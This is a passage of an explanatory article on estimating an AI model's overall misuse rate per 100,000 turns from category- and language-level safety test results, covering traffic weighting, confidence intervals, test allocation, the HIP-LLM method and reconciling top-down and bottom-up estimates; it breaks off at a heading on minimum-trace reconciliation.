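# Estimating overall misuse rates of AI models from safety test results by category

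## What a misuse rate is and what safety tests measure

The misuse rate of an AI model is the share of its replies, across a whole deployment, that give content or help the developer's rules forbid. A deployment is a model in use by real people through a product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool. Each reply counts as one assistant turn, and because forbidden replies are rare in most products, developers usually state the rate per 100,000 assistant turns. Developers and regulators would like to know the rate before release, when nobody can yet observe it. At that point they have safety test results, which are failure percentages on batches of prompts, sorted by type of harm and often by language.

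Safety test results and misuse rates can differ greatly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's test results for several GPT-5 models with rates in ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 produced hateful content on 11.7% of the test prompts in that category but in only 11.4 of every 100,000 turns in actual use, about a thousandth of the test rate.

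### What the rate counts

An evaluator can measure a misuse rate directly by drawing N turns at random from the deployment, labelling each one, and dividing the number labelled harmful, K, by N. K is usually smaller than the number of misuse attempts because it excludes requests the model refuses, such as a request to write a scam email. The number of harmful requests can therefore double while the misuse rate stays the same, if the model refuses a larger share of them.

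Some tests report the chance that a model fails at least once in a series of tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a score of this kind for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a model that fails on one try in 100 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. This score is useful for assessing the risk from a determined attacker, who needs only one success, but it does not estimate the failure rate per reply. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes this limitation in its own results over 100 repetitions.

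A misuse rate also does not measure harm done in the world. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, shows the further steps needed to estimate financial liability in one case. It multiplies GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright-related requests inside known jailbreak templates by the roughly 1% of real queries that look like jailbreaks. The product, 6 per 100,000 queries, is in effect a misuse rate, and comes to about 220 bad replies a year on a platform with 3.65 million annual queries. Multiplying those replies by the chance that an infringement leads to litigation or payment (about 0.2%) and by a typical damages award (about $31,600) gives a liability on the order of $10,000 a year.

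Yu and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration. They had no figure for how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright, so they used all jailbreaks instead, and US awards range from hundreds of dollars to millions. Still, the calculation correctly applies enforcement and severity after the misuse rate, which counts each reply that helps with misuse once, whether it involves pirated software or a weapon.

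### How safety tests are organised

A safety test set is a list of prompts, each labelled with the kind of harm it invites and often with its language. A cell is a combination of harm category and language, and its test failure rate is the share of its prompts that the model answers harmfully. Even a large set can have few prompts per cell. According to *BabelSafe* (2026), the earlier multilingual set PolyGuardPrompts has 29,000 samples across 14 hazard categories and 17 languages, which would be about 120 per cell if they were spread evenly. MultiJail, another earlier multilingual set, has 315 English prompts in total, with translations into nine other languages.

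In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes jointly tested two models on a grid of five harm categories and ten languages, including English and Swahili, with 100 to 251 prompts per category. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. An evaluator therefore cannot safely fill in a missing cell by assuming that a language does worse than English in every category. The share of unacceptable responses is also not quite a rate of harmful help, because a response had to be relevant as well to count as acceptable, and some of the prompts were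 benign.

The choice of categories matters too. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated test sets inherit the harm categories of their English source. It instead uses a set of 25 subcategories for each country, drawn from local institutions, platforms and law. These should fit local risks better, but they no longer match from one country to the next.

Developers often organize their reports by risk area. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has separate parts for chemical and biological risks, cyber risks, harmful requests, and agentic safety, which concerns models that act through tools. The tests range from single requests to long conversations and whole computer tasks, so their percentages do not share a common unit. To use any of these percentages in a misuse rate, someone first has to work out what it implies per assistant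 turn.

### Why a 10% test failure rate is not a 10% misuse rate

Test builders choose hard prompts on purpose. OpenAI describes its main set as "deliberately created to be difficult", built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Hard prompts are practical because failures are rare in ordinary conversations. At 11.4 failures per 100,000 turns, an evaluator would have to read nearly 9,000 turns for each failure, and would need a great many failures to tell two models apart. With a set of hard prompts, testers can get a good indication in an afternoon of whether a new model does better than the old one on the same prompts.

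Suppose a model fails on 10% of a test's fraud prompts, and one real turn in 500 is a request for help with fraud. If the real requests were exactly as hard as the test prompts, fraud would contribute 20 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, or 0.02%. The figure is lower if most real requests are clumsier and easier to recognise, but it could be higher if people ask in ways that the test builders did not think of. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks rely mainly or solely on pass-fail proportions, and they object to calling these proportions probabilities of unsafe behaviour. They prefer "observed frequency", which does not imply a rate in real use.

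The system tested may also differ from the one people use. OpenAI runs its difficult prompts on the model without system-level safeguards, such as separate classifiers that block harmful exchanges. Anthropic found that its models handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt, the standing text that the chatbot gives the model. A failure rate for the bare model will therefore tend to overstate the rate in the finished product.

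### Adding up cells

One identity connects cells to the whole:

misuse rate = sum over all cells of (traffic weight × failure rate)

The traffic weight is the share of all assistant turns that fall in the cell, and the failure rate is the share of those turns in which the model gives harmful help. Software reliability engineers call the full set of weights an operational profile. If 300 of every 100,000 turns fall in a cell and the model fails on 2% of them, the cell contributes 6 harmful replies. Adding up the harmful replies from every cell gives the total per 100,000 turns. This total is exact if every turn belongs to exactly one cell and the failure rates are those for real requests. Analysts introduce errors when they use a test failure rate in place of the real one or guess the weights.

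A cell's contribution is its weight multiplied by its failure rate. Contributions can be added because they all have the same denominator, the total number of turns, whereas each failure rate is a share of the requests in its own cell. If one cell has 900 requests per 100,000 turns and a failure rate of 1%, and another has 100 requests per 100,000 turns and a failure rate of 10%, their contributions are 9 and 10. The total is 19 per 100,000 turns, or 1.9% of the 1,000 requests. The sum of the two failure rates, 11%, is meaningless, and their simple average, 5.5%, would be right only if both cells had equal traffic.

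The overall misuse rate covers every turn, so ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet formulas, also need a cell. Nearly all turns fall in that cell, so its weight is close to 1, and even a very small failure rate there can add about as much to the overall rate as a dangerous category does.

The requirement that each turn belong to exactly one cell often fails in practice. Williams and colleagues run a separate set of grading instructions for each harm category, so a single reply can count under both violence and violent wrongdoing. If 30 turns per 100,000 carry one label, 20 carry another, and 10 of these turns carry both, the categories sum to 50 but only 40 turns went wrong. In general, the true total lies between the largest single category and the sum of all categories, and it can't be determined more precisely from category figures alone. Researchers can solve this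 by recording whether each turn broke any rule, or by using a fixed rule to give each turn one primary category. They also need a fixed rule for assigning turns to languages, because people mix languages within a conversation. Vij and colleagues saw mixed-language responses in eight of their ten languages.

### Counts, uncertainty and graders

The failure rate measured in a test depends partly on chance. If a model fails on each prompt in a cell independently and with the same probability p, the number of failures K in N prompts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The observed rate K/N estimates p. Its standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from p, is √(p(1 − p)/N), calculated using K/N in place of the unknown p. For 10 failures in 100 prompts, the standard error is 3 percentage points.

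A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The usual rule of thumb is to go two standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 4% to 16% in this case. This rule works badly for small counts, and when there are no failures it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Large samples can have small counts too. GPT-5's hate rate comes from a sample of about 200,000 conversations, which implies only about 23 flagged turns and a standard error of about 2.4 per 100,000.

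A prior assigns a plausibility to each possible rate before anyone looks at the counts, and Bayesian methods combine it with the data. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half a failure and half a success to the record, so the estimate for K failures in N turns becomes (K + ½)/(N + 1). With no failures in 200,000 turns, the estimate is 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero.

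None of this arithmetic corrects for the choice of prompts. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are larger because the selection of questions adds random variation. For a misuse rate, the relevant population is real traffic, which resembles the test prompts even less than that wider population does. A narrow interval around a failure rate on hard prompts is therefore no evidence that the rate in real use is close to it.

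Every count also depends on a grader, the person or model that labels a response as harmful or not. When Vij and colleagues had people check a model grader's labels, the people disagreed with the model on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the model had labeled as harmless a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content. In live traffic, where nearly every turn is harmless, false alarms are a greater concern than missed harmful responses. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,000 adds about 100 per 100,000 to the measured rate, almost nine times the rate of hateful content in GPT-5's traffic.

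### An invented example

The following figures describe an imaginary chatbot with two harm categories and two languages. The traffic column gives requests per 100,000 assistant turns, and the other columns give the results of a safety test run before release.

| Cell | Requests per 100,000 turns | Test prompts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, English | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| Fraud, Swahili | 20 | 50 | 3 |
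| Weapons, English | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| Weapons, Swahili | 2 | 20 | 1 |

To simplify the arithmetic, the example assumes that the test prompts in each cell are as hard as the real requests there, that the grader makes no mistakes, that no turn belongs to two cells, and that the model never fails on the other 99,528 turns. The remaining problem is that there were only six failures in all. None of them were in the second-busiest cell, and the Swahili weapons rate depends on a single reply.

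An analyst working bottom-up estimates a failure rate for each cell, multiplies it by the cell's traffic weight and adds the four results. An analyst working top-down estimates the misuse rate of the whole chatbot, then divides it among the cells by assumed proportions. To reconcile the two, the analyst adjusts the cell and total estimates until the cells' contributions add up to the total, changing the less certain estimates more.

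## Adding up category results with traffic weights

Bottom-up aggregation puts test results into the identity for the misuse rate in place of the unknown failure rates. If cell i has traffic weight wᵢ, and the model failed on kᵢ of its nᵢ test prompts, the estimate is

estimated misuse rate = sum over all cells of wᵢ × kᵢ/nᵢ

Survey statisticians call this a stratified mean, where a stratum is a part of the population that they sample separately. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples. The average of a random sample from a stratum is right on average for that stratum, and the weights are the true shares of the population. How the evaluator divides the prompts among cells therefore doesn't change the average result. For example, Swahili weapons requests can make up a far larger share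 of the test than of real traffic, because their small traffic weight corrects the imbalance. This reasoning applies only if each cell's prompts are a random sample of the real requests there, which deliberately hard prompts are not.

### Three answers to the four-cell example

For the imaginary chatbot, English fraud contributes 400 × 2/200 = 4.0 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, Swahili fraud 20 × 3/50 = 1.2, English weapons 0, and Swahili weapons 2 × 1/20 = 0.1. The total is 5.3 harmful replies per 100,000 turns.

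An analyst could ignore the traffic in each of the four cells and simply pool the tests or average the failure rates. Pooling gives 6 failures in 470 prompts, or 1.28%, which implies about 6.0 harmful replies from the 472 harmful requests per 100,000 turns. Averaging the four failure rates (1%, 6%, 0% and 5%) gives 3%, or about 14.2 harmful replies. Like traffic weighting, both methods take a weighted average of the same four failure rates and differ only in the weights.

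| Cell | Failure rate | Share of real harmful requests | Share of tests (pooling) | Equal shares (plain average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, English | 1% | 84.7% | 42.6% | 25% |
| Fraud, Swahili | 6% | 4.2% | 10.6% | 25% |
| Weapons, English | 0% | 10.6% | 42.6% | 25% |
| Weapons, Swahili | 5% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 25% |
| Harmful replies per 100,000 turns | | 5.3 | 6.0 | 14.2 |

The plain average is far too high because it gives half its weight to the Swahili cells, which have the highest failure rates but receive under 5% of the harmful requests. Pooling comes close to the right answer only because two errors happen to offset each other. It gives the Swahili cells about three times their proper weight, which raises the estimate, and gives English weapons, where the tests found no failures, four times its proper weight, which lowers it. If the testers had written 20 English weapons prompts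 instead of 200 and still seen no failures, pooling would have given 9.8, while the weighted sum would still be 5.3.

### The uncertainty of the total

If the test results in different cells are independent and the weights are known, the variance of the total is

variance = sum over all cells of wᵢ² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ

where pᵢ is the cell's failure rate. Each term is the binomial variance of one failure rate multiplied by the square of its weight. The square makes busy cells dominate. Measured in harmful replies per 100,000 turns, the terms are 7.92 for English fraud, 0.45 for Swahili fraud, 0.01 for Swahili weapons and zero for English weapons. They add up to 8.38, and the standard error is the square root, about 2.9.

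English fraud thus supplies about 95% of the variance, although its failure rate seems the best measured of the three cells with failures. Each failure in its 200 tests adds two harmful replies per 100,000 turns to the estimate, so one more would have raised it from 5.3 to 7.3. Each failure in the Swahili weapons tests adds only 0.1. A range of two standard errors either side of 5.3 runs from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to about 11.

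The English weapons cell wrongly adds zero to both the total and the variance because its 200 tests showed no failures. If the model's true failure rate on these requests were 1%, 200 tests would still show no failures about 13% of the time, and the requests would contribute 0.5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns. That would be a small part of this total but the largest source of help with weapons.

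### Spreading a test budget

Adding one test to a cell reduces the variance of the total by roughly w²p(1 − p)/n². A tester with a fixed number of tests should move them to the cells where this reduction is largest, until the reductions are equal. The number of tests in each cell is then proportional to w × √(p(1 − p)), the cell's traffic weight times the standard deviation of a single test result. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman.

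The rule needs the failure rates, which the tests are meant to estimate. Using the observed rates would give English weapons no tests, because a cell without failures has an estimated standard deviation of zero. *TS-Neyman* (2026) warns that a rule that relies on early results can also assign too many tests to cells whose first few results happened to vary a lot. It proposes drawing variances at random from those that are plausible given the data so far, so that uncertain cells keep getting tests.

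Another remedy is to add a constant to each standard deviation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this on four general benchmarks in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, using a smaller model's answers to guess where the larger model's results would vary. With 70 labelled answers, their method had up to 28% lower mean squared error than uniform random sampling. Their constant was 0.75, and the standard deviation of a pass-fail result is at most 0.5, so their design tests no group of questions at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. This keeps it fairly close to sampling in proportion to group size.

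The table below compares four plans for the chatbot. It keeps the observed failure rates but assumes 0.5% for English weapons.

| | Original tests | In proportion to traffic | Neyman allocation | Every cell measured to within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, English | 200 | 398 | 386 | 396 |
| Fraud, Swahili | 50 | 20 | 46 | 63 |
| Weapons, English | 200 | 50 | 34 | 796 |
| Weapons, Swahili | 20 | 2 | 4 | 76 |
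| All tests | 470 | 470 | 470 | 1,331 |
| Standard error of total | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Neyman allocation reduces the standard error from 2.9 to 2.2 without adding tests, and allocation in proportion to traffic does almost as well. This fits the advice in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* to start with proportional sampling, since unequal allocation can increase the error when the tester misjudges where results vary most.

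But both plans give the weapons cells too few tests. With 34 tests and a true failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of seeing no failures in English weapons is 84%. Although this hardly affects the total, a developer also needs to know the failure rate for weapons. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds a related problem in decisions on whether to release an updated model, where Neyman allocation can give the prompts that matter most for the decision a low chance of being labelled.

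The tester therefore needs a second objective. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou, 2012) sets a limit on the relative error of every stratum as well as of the total, and finds the smallest sample that meets all the limits. The last column of the table applies this method, limiting the standard error in each cell to at most half the cell's failure rate. This requires nearly three times as many tests, most of them in the English weapons cell, and the standard error of the total barely changes.

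With a fixed budget, a tester can instead give more weight to errors in rare cells. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows that when errors in the rare class are weighted up by exactly the factor by which it is outnumbered, the best split depends only on how variable each class is. For the chatbot, ignoring traffic in this way would give the Swahili weapons cell 164 of the 470 tests, compared with 4 under Neyman allocation. The choice between these plans depends on how much the developer values knowing the rate in each category, which can't be calculated from a formula for the total.

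### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers had the same problem decades before language models. A program may contain many faults, but its users only experience those their own use triggers. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and two colleagues introduced the operational profile in a 1987 book. Musa (1996) recalls in *The Operational Profile* that the purpose was to make tests as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use. Musa (1993) also used the profile in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* to decide which functions deserved the most development effort. In an example profile from Musa (1999), 18% of a telephone service's operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones and 15% are faxes.

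A count of faults is a poor guide to reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an older study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults observed in that study each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

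Zhao separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. Most safety test sets are debug tests. They can still help estimate reliability if the tester knows how likely each case was to enter the test and reweights the results to match real use. But reweighting can't make up for kinds of request that the test left out.

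### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies operational profiles to language models with a method called HIP-LLM. HIP-LLM estimates the probability of success on a task, which is one minus the failure rate.

The analyst divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reading, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. The tests give the number of successes and attempts for each subdomain. HIP-LLM assumes that success rates within a domain cluster around a common average, so the estimate for a subdomain with little data also draws on results from the other subdomains in that domain (partial pooling). It treats different domains as independent, so a poor result in coding does not change the estimate for reading.

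A domain's success rate is the sum of its subdomains' rates, each multiplied by that subdomain's share of the domain's use. The overall rate is the sum of the domains' rates, each multiplied by that domain's share of all use. Multiplying the two shares gives the ordinary weight of a cell, so this is the bottom-up estimator calculated in two stages, which also gives a rate for each domain.

The analyst must also supply a prior for each domain's average and for how tightly its subdomains cluster. Since people rarely hold such beliefs precisely, HIP-LLM accepts ranges, such as an average success rate between 80% and 90%. It repeats the calculation for many priors within the ranges and reports the lowest and highest results at each point. In a simpler case, suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and each prior counts as much as 20 tasks. Priors with averages from 50% to 90% then give estimates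 from 83% to 90%. After 9,000 successes in 10,000 tasks, the same priors all give about 90%.

HIP-LLM can convert the result into the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. For a misuse rate of 5.3 per 100,000, the chance of no harmful reply in 10,000 turns would be about 59%. This assumes turns fail independently, which is doubtful within a conversation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues intend the method for separate tasks in fresh sessions, not long conversations or agents.

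HIP-LLM tested its method on four models with two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, none of them about safety. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, a multiple-choice test at high school level. HIP-LLM then varied the assumed share of reading tasks that resemble RACE-H. The weighted average of GPT-4o's scores is 87.3% when that share is 10%, 72.4% when it is 51.7%, and 58.8% when it is 90%, so the failure rate more than triples without any change in the model. HIP-LLM's envelopes for the three mixes were well separated for GPT-4o but largely overlapped for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H.

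These experiments show how much the weights can matter, but not what they are in practice. The team had no usage data and mostly set the weights by benchmark size. It describes this as a demonstration, not a suitable choice for a real deployment.

They also ran a simulation with a known overall reliability of 58.6%, using correct weights, weights with errors of up to 20%, and weights based on dataset size. With 1,900 results, a simple Bayesian model missed by 0.8 percentage points using the correct weights, 1.2 using the weights with errors, and 1.3 using the weights based on dataset size. With ten times as many results, it missed by 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively, so the correct weights did worst. The other weights were apparently close enough to correct that chance variation affected the estimates more than the choice of weights did.

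In HIP-LLM's results on the larger samples, under two of the three sets of weights, the medians lie below the accompanying 90% interval, which is impossible. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that HIP-LLM is more accurate than simpler methods.

### Different users, different rates

In November 2026 Zhao, one of HIP-LLM's developers, argued that any statement of a language model's reliability has to specify the users and conditions of use. Two groups can send the same model different mixes of tasks, phrase the same task differently, and disagree about what counts as a failure. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

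For misuse, the developer's rules largely determine what counts as a failure, but the other two reasons still apply fully. If the imaginary chatbot served mainly Swahili speakers, with the traffic figures for the two languages swapped, the same test results would give 26.7 harmful replies per 100,000 turns instead of 5.3. A developer can still state one misuse rate for its whole deployment, and a regulator interested in the total would want that figure. But a business that builds its own product on the model can't assume that the same rate will apply to its product.

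Zhao proposes attaching each claim to a named population, a version of the service and a confidence level. In one invented example, a company accepts a customer support model only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations, so it would reject a model with an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. Nobody has yet tested the whole procedure. Zhao also concedes that it does not cover attackers who adapt to a model's defences, because they choose their requests in response to what works. This is a serious limitation for estimating misuse rates, because some of the most dangerous requests come from such attackers.

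### Uncertain and shifting weights

An error in a weight changes the total by the error times the cell's failure rate. Because the weights add up to 1, if one is too high, another must be too low, and the net effect depends on the difference between their cells' failure rates. If all cells failed equally often, wrong weights would not change the total. In misuse estimates, excess weight on a harmful category usually comes from ordinary requests, which almost never produce a failure, so almost nothing offsets the increase in that category's contribution. For example, overstating fraud traffic by 50% also overstates the estimated number of harmful replies about fraud by 50%.

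When the weight and the failure rate are both uncertain, and independent of each other, their relative errors combine approximately as

(relative error of contribution)² ≈ (relative error of w)² + (relative error of p)²

For English fraud, two failures in 200 tests give a failure rate with a relative standard error of about 70%. A 30% error in the traffic weight raises the error in the category's contribution to the overall misuse rate only to about 76%. With 200 failures in 20,000 tests, the failure rate would be known to within 7%, but the contribution would still be uncertain by about 31%. At that point, more testing would help little without better information about traffic.

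Weights for rare categories are hard to estimate, even from real traffic. A sample of 10,000 turns would contain about 40 English requests for help with fraud, enough to estimate that category's weight to within about 16%. It would most likely contain no Swahili weapons requests, since these occur twice in 100,000 turns.

Studies of ordinary software disagree about how much errors in the profile affect reliability estimates. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) review several of them in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*. In one by Musa, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile in 99.4% of the configurations studied. But *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* found that the error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. Pietrantuono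 and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the models and the software studied.

One method models the weights with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about shares that add up to 1. The analyst starts with an assumed count of requests for each cell and adds real requests as they arrive. A cell's expected weight is its share of the total count. To get the expected failure rate of the whole service, the analyst multiplies each cell's expected weight by its expected failure rate and adds the results. In a worked example with five cells, swapping the weights of the least reliable cell (10%) and a more reliable one (40%) raises the overall failure rate from 0.0026 to 0.0052.

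They then tested five web services that process text, such as a language detector, giving every cell equal weight. They ran the services under a "true" profile that differed from those weights by about 30%. The estimate from 500 tests missed the true failure rate by 0.0243 on average. After 2,500 further requests under the true profile, the average error fell to 0.0051. The new requests improved the estimates of the cell failure rates as well as the weights, so the gain is not due to better weights alone.

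Weights also change after release. Pietrantuono and colleagues note that new functions change how people use software, and that a use that seemed unlikely beforehand can become the norm. A new language model can change usage just by being better. If the imaginary chatbot's next version writes much better Swahili, and Swahili requests of both harmful kinds quadruple as new users arrive, the misuse rate rises from 5.3 to 9.2 per 100,000 turns even if every cell's failure rate stays the same. A model known for rarely refusing may also attract more people who want harmful help, so the weights would depend partly on the failure rates.

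When use changes, old traffic data can make the estimate worse. In a second experiment, Pietrantuono and colleagues changed the profile partway through and used their method to set how much of the history to keep. After a large change, the average error was 0.019, compared with 0.054 when they kept all the history and 0.084 for the original test estimate. The method assumes that only the weights change and that requests within each cell stay the same. If new users ask in new ways, the cell failure rates need to be measured again. The method also can't help before release, because there is no new traffic yet. At that stage, an analyst can calculate the total under several plausible sets of weights and report the range. For this chatbot, the range would run at least from 5.3 to 9.2, before any allowance for the small number of failures.

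## Splitting an overall rate among categories and reconciling estimates that disagree

Top-down allocation divides one overall misuse rate, r, among the categories. If the analyst assigns a share pⱼ of harmful replies to category j, that category contributes pⱼ × r. The shares add up to 1, so the contributions add up to r. This method doesn't require testing any category separately, but each category's estimate is only as accurate as its assumed share.

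### Where the total comes from

Developers can estimate the overall misuse rate by sampling live traffic. Suppose the developer of the imaginary chatbot samples 200,000 turns from the model in use and finds 16 harmful replies: 11 about fraud in English, 3 about fraud in Swahili and 2 about weapons in English. The estimated overall rate is 8 per 100,000 turns, with a standard error of about 2, or 25% of the estimate. The estimated rate for weapons in English is 1 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 70% of the estimate. The main reason to start from the overall rate is that it is much easier to estimate than the rates for individual categories.

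No such sample exists before a new model's release, so the developer has to use the earlier model's total. The developer can keep the figure of 8 or adjust it by comparing the two models on the same tests. If the new model fails half as often, the adjusted total is 4, assuming the improvement on difficult test prompts carries over to ordinary requests.

### Choosing the shares

The simplest way to split a total is by each category's historical share. In the sample above, English fraud accounts for 11 of 16 harmful replies, so an analyst who expects a total of 8 would assign it 5.5. Swahili fraud would get 1.5, English weapons 1.0 and Swahili weapons 0.

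With data from several periods, the analyst can average the shares or pool the counts:

average of shares: pⱼ = (1/T) × sum over periods of yⱼₜ/yₜ

pooled share: pⱼ = (sum over periods of yⱼₜ) / (sum over periods of yₜ)

Here T is the number of periods, yⱼₜ is the number of harmful replies in category j in period t, and yₜ is the number in all categories. If fraud accounts for 9 of 10 harmful replies in one period and 20 of 40 in the next, the average of the shares is 70% but the pooled share is 58%. *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* (Spiliotis, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2020) notes that an earlier comparison of 21 ways to divide a total favoured these two. Pooling is usually safer for rare failures, because averaging gives a period with one harmful reply as much influence as a period with 40, and the average can't be calculated if a period has none.

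Both methods assume that the new model's failures are split among categories in the same proportions as the old one's. Suppose the old model gave 7 harmful replies about fraud and 1 about weapons per 100,000 turns, and the new one gives 4 of each. The total is still 8, so historical shares put weapons at 1, a quarter of the true figure, and the developer could not detect the error from the total. A category with no recorded failures gets a share of zero, however high the total rises. This is a particular problem when the new model can help with a task that the old one was too weak to help with.

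Forecast shares respond to such changes. The analyst estimates every cell, divides each estimate by their sum, and uses the resulting shares only to split the total. The chatbot's test results gave contributions of 4.0 for English fraud, 1.2 for Swahili fraud, 0 for English weapons and 0.1 for Swahili weapons. Scaled to a total of 8, these become 6.0, 1.8, 0 and 0.2. The zero is now in English weapons, where the tests had no failures, instead of Swahili weapons, where the traffic sample had none. OTexts' *Single level approaches*, part of an online forecasting textbook, extends the method to several levels by multiplying shares, such as fraud's share of the total and Swahili's share of fraud.

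Safety tests are well suited to forecasting each category's share of the overall rate, because any exaggeration common to all categories cancels out. If the test prompts in every category are so hard that the model fails on them ten times as often as on real requests, the estimated rates are ten times too high but the shares are correct. If the exaggeration is tenfold for fraud and only twofold for weapons, fraud gets too large a share. A developer needs some traffic data to find out whether the exaggeration is the same across categories.

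Forecasters disagree about whether top-down allocation can ever be unbiased. OTexts lists bias as a disadvantage of all top-down methods, even when the estimate of the total is unbiased. *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two parts always have the same expected value, so giving each part half of an unbiased estimate of the total is also unbiased. The same reasoning works for any shares that are constant and known. Each category's share of misuse is unlikely to stay constant, since developers try to fix the categories in which the last model did worst.

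### Filling in a table from its totals

Sometimes an analyst has new totals for each category and for each language, but not for each combination of the two. Iterative proportional fitting estimates the combinations, starting from an older table. The analyst multiplies each row by whatever factor makes it match its new total, then does the same for each column. Adjusting the columns changes the row totals, so the analyst repeats both steps until the rows and columns all match their new totals. J. Kruithof published the method in 1937 for telephone traffic, and W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan reinvented it in 1940 for census tables.

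Suppose an old model gave 12 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, divided among four combinations of misuse category and language as in the first row below. The new model also gives 12, but monitoring shows that 9 involve fraud and 3 involve weapons, and that 7 of the 12 are in English and 5 are in Swahili.

| Step | Fraud, English | Fraud, Swahili | Weapons, English | Weapons, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
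| Old table | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Match category totals | 7.20 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Match language totals | 5.79 | 2.73 | 1.21 | 2.27 |
| Match category totals again | 6.12 | 2.88 | 1.04 | 1.96 |
| Match language totals again | 5.98 | 2.98 | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| Final result | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Swahili weapons could have any value from 0 to 3 and the table would still match the new totals. The method gives 2 because it preserves one relationship from the old table. The old model gave 8 times as many harmful replies about fraud as about weapons in English, and twice as many in Swahili, so the English ratio was four times the Swahili ratio. In the final table the ratios are 6 and 1.5, and the English ratio is still four times the Swahili ratio. If the new model has a weakness specific to Swahili weapons requests, this relationship no longer holds and the estimates will be wrong in all four cells.

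A zero in the old table distorts the estimates even more here than in simple top-down allocation. Multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so if the old table had no Swahili weapons failures, the final result would be 4, 5, 3 and 0, with the estimate for Swahili fraud rising from 3 to 5. Analysts can avoid this by starting from a small positive number instead of zero, but the result then depends on the number they choose.

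The method also treats the new totals as exact. If one team's counts by category add up to 12 harmful replies and another team's counts by language add up to 13, no table can match both, and someone has to decide which figures to change.

### Coherence and the summing matrix

An analyst with both test results and a traffic sample has the same problem, because adding up the cells gives one total and the sample gives another. Forecasters call such figures base estimates, which are made separately before anyone tries to make them agree. Estimates are coherent if the parts add up to the totals, and reconciliation adjusts them so that they do. Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to national accounting, and to 1942 work by Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade on the precision of the accounts' components.

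The summing matrix, S, records which parts belong to which totals. It has a row for each estimate and a column for each of the smallest parts, with a 1 wherever the part counts towards the estimate. For two categories and their total, it is:

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Category A | 1 | 0 |
| Category B | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying S by a column of category rates gives the total followed by the two rates. A set of estimates is coherent if it can be produced this way. The estimates 30, 20 and 10 are coherent, but 45, 20 and 10 are not, because 20 and 10 add up to 30.

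### Minimum-trace reconciliation

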